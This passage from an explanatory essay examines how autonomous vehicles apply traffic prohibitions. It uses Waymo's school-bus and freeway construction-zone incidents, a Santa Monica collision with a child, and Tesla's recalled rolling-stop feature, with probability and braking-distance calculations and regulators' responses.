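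A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent a question to *remote assistance*, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

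A car can follow a prohibition only if it recognises the prohibited state. The law forbids passing a bus with active signals, but the agent had just told the car that this bus had none. A list of forbidden states is meant to reduce their probability to zero, but it has the same weakness. Suppose a fleet is absolutely banned from passing school buses with active signals. If it meets 5,000 of these buses a week and mistakes one in 1,000 for a bus with its signals off, it will still pass about five illegally every week.

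The car needn't have treated the answer as conclusive. In a made-up example, suppose the car's sensors give a 95 percent chance that the signals are active, and that remote agents are wrong 2 percent of the time. After the agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}\approx 28\%.$$

A second "No" from an agent whose mistakes are independent would reduce it to 0.8 percent. A car that needed to be 99 percent sure before passing would wait after one answer and pass after two. If it had to be completely certain, as under a strict ban, it might never pass a parked school bus. The developer again has to choose a threshold, this time for evidence about the present rather than for future risks.

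German law requires a car to check any manoeuvre that its technical supervisor prescribes, and to refuse one that would endanger people. In a case like the one in Austin, that safeguard would help only if the car also checked the facts its supervisor supplied. The Austin car had requested help identifying what was in front of it, and a car that relies on a wrong answer will not detect the danger in the manoeuvre that follows.

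Before this violation, NHTSA had asked Waymo in a December 2025 letter what part remote assistance played around stopped school buses, and what criteria the car or the agent used to decide that the car could proceed. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about driverless companies' use of remote operators, School Bus Fleet reports. If the November 2025 update only changed how the car ranked its aims, it couldn't have prevented this violation, because the car passed the bus after a person gave it the wrong answer.

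### Closed roadworks and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway roadworks. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo's filing for a recall of 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 entries into construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure.

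Waymo attributed the problem to cars that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The school-bus cases involved the same two kinds of failure. Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May incidents, began updating the cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

The update improved recognition and gave construction zones a more appropriate priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This is sensible because the car can be more careful before it is sure, and because slowing down is useful if it has already entered a zone by mistake.

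But the incursions continued on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were running a *traffic break*, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety".

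A department spokesperson said the restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the roadworks incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also restricted its freeway service in other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance.

California replaced one prohibition with another that is easier for a car to apply. A car may mistake a row of cones for something else, but its map shows whether it is on a freeway. The Austin school district's demand would have had the same advantage, since a car can tell the time more reliably than it can read a bus's signals. The car that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 a.m. would not have been driving if Waymo had accepted that demand.

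These wider bans also prohibit a lot of harmless driving. The Austin district wanted Waymo cars off the road for a total of more than eight hours a day, and most freeway trips never come near a closed lane. Such bans make the most sense as temporary measures, until a company can show that its cars recognise the narrower situation.

### The collision in Santa Monica

A car can also endanger someone without entering any state the law forbids. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It turned left and drove up the next street at 17 mph, where five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran across the street through the gap in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She fell, then walked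 to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit at that spot, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's faster reaction reduced the energy of the impact by more than four-fifths. The car would get no credit for this benefit to the child under a ban on hitting pedestrians.

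But the comparison begins when the girl appears, with the car already at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so braking from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from $\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9$ mph. If the car had been doing 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her. A slightly lower speed before anyone is in danger can therefore determine whether a car stops in time. This doesn't prove that 15 mph would have prevented the collision, because Waymo's speeds are approximate and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

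NHTSA is investigating that earlier choice in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. NHTSA also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times. If the car drove as intended, better pedestrian recognition would not be enough, and Waymo would have to change the intended behavior.

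In the simulated city, a car with both sets of states forbidden drives at 15 mph on a 25 mph street whenever pedestrian traffic is heavy. This rule would have applied to the Santa Monica car only if it had classified the pedestrian traffic as heavy, but most of the children and parents may have been around the corner or inside parked vehicles. A rule based on the time of day and the distance to a school would not depend on counting people.

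### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because Tesla had designed them to. From October 2020, some cars with the company's "Full Self-Driving Beta", driver-assistance software that needs an attentive human driver, could pass a stop sign without coming to a complete stop. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed seven conditions that all had to hold:

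1. The feature was on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

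The car then went through at between 0.1 and 5.6 mph. If any condition failed, it came to a complete stop.

Tesla tolerated a small violation where it thought the risk was low. The tolerance in the simulated city caps total neglect over a trip, but the seven conditions set no limit on how many stop signs a car could roll through, so a trip with twenty quiet intersections could include twenty violations. The conditions work more like a list of permitted actions that includes an exception to the traffic law.

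Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and no cars or pedestrians were present. NHTSA responded that federal law prohibits manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects (Insurance Journal, 2022). In its letter acknowledging the recall, it wrote that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash (NHTSA). NHTSA therefore treated the feature as a defect even though it worked as designed and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries it had caused.

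Musk's defence has some force for pedestrians the car has seen, because a car at 5.6 mph that responds within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in under 2 metres and could probably avoid them. But the conditions require only that the car *detects* nobody. If it misses a cyclist, it treats the intersection as empty and rolls through, just as a car that misses a school bus's signals treats the bus as one it may pass. A complete stop gives the sensors more time and protects people whether or not the car has seen them.

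The benefit was also very small. By continuing at 5.6 mph instead of stopping, a car that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² saves about 1.3 seconds plus any time it would have stood still. A Tesla at an empty intersection could always obey the law and drive on a moment later. Goodall's car at the fallen branch has a much better reason to break a rule, because it can't continue without crossing the line.

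### Tesla's driving software since the recall

Disabling the rolling stop didn't end the violations. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software. Fortune (2023) lists problems including driving straight on from a turn-only lane and failing to stop completely at stop signs. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, Tesla acknowledged that some manoeuvres "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" and increase the risk of a collision if the driver didn't intervene.

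A larger investigation began in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and includes cases of cars running red lights. The regulator was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Reuters (2025). Some describe cars driving against traffic during a lane change.

Tesla had chosen to permit the rolling stops that NHTSA objected to. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it would also assess whether the system can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them appropriately. A car that runs a red light because it misread the signal needs a different repair from one whose developers allowed it to roll through.

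NHTSA has also moved a separate investigation, into how the software performs in reduced visibility, from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis that involves nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA). The red-light investigation was still active at that point, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, one day after the car's launch in Austin.
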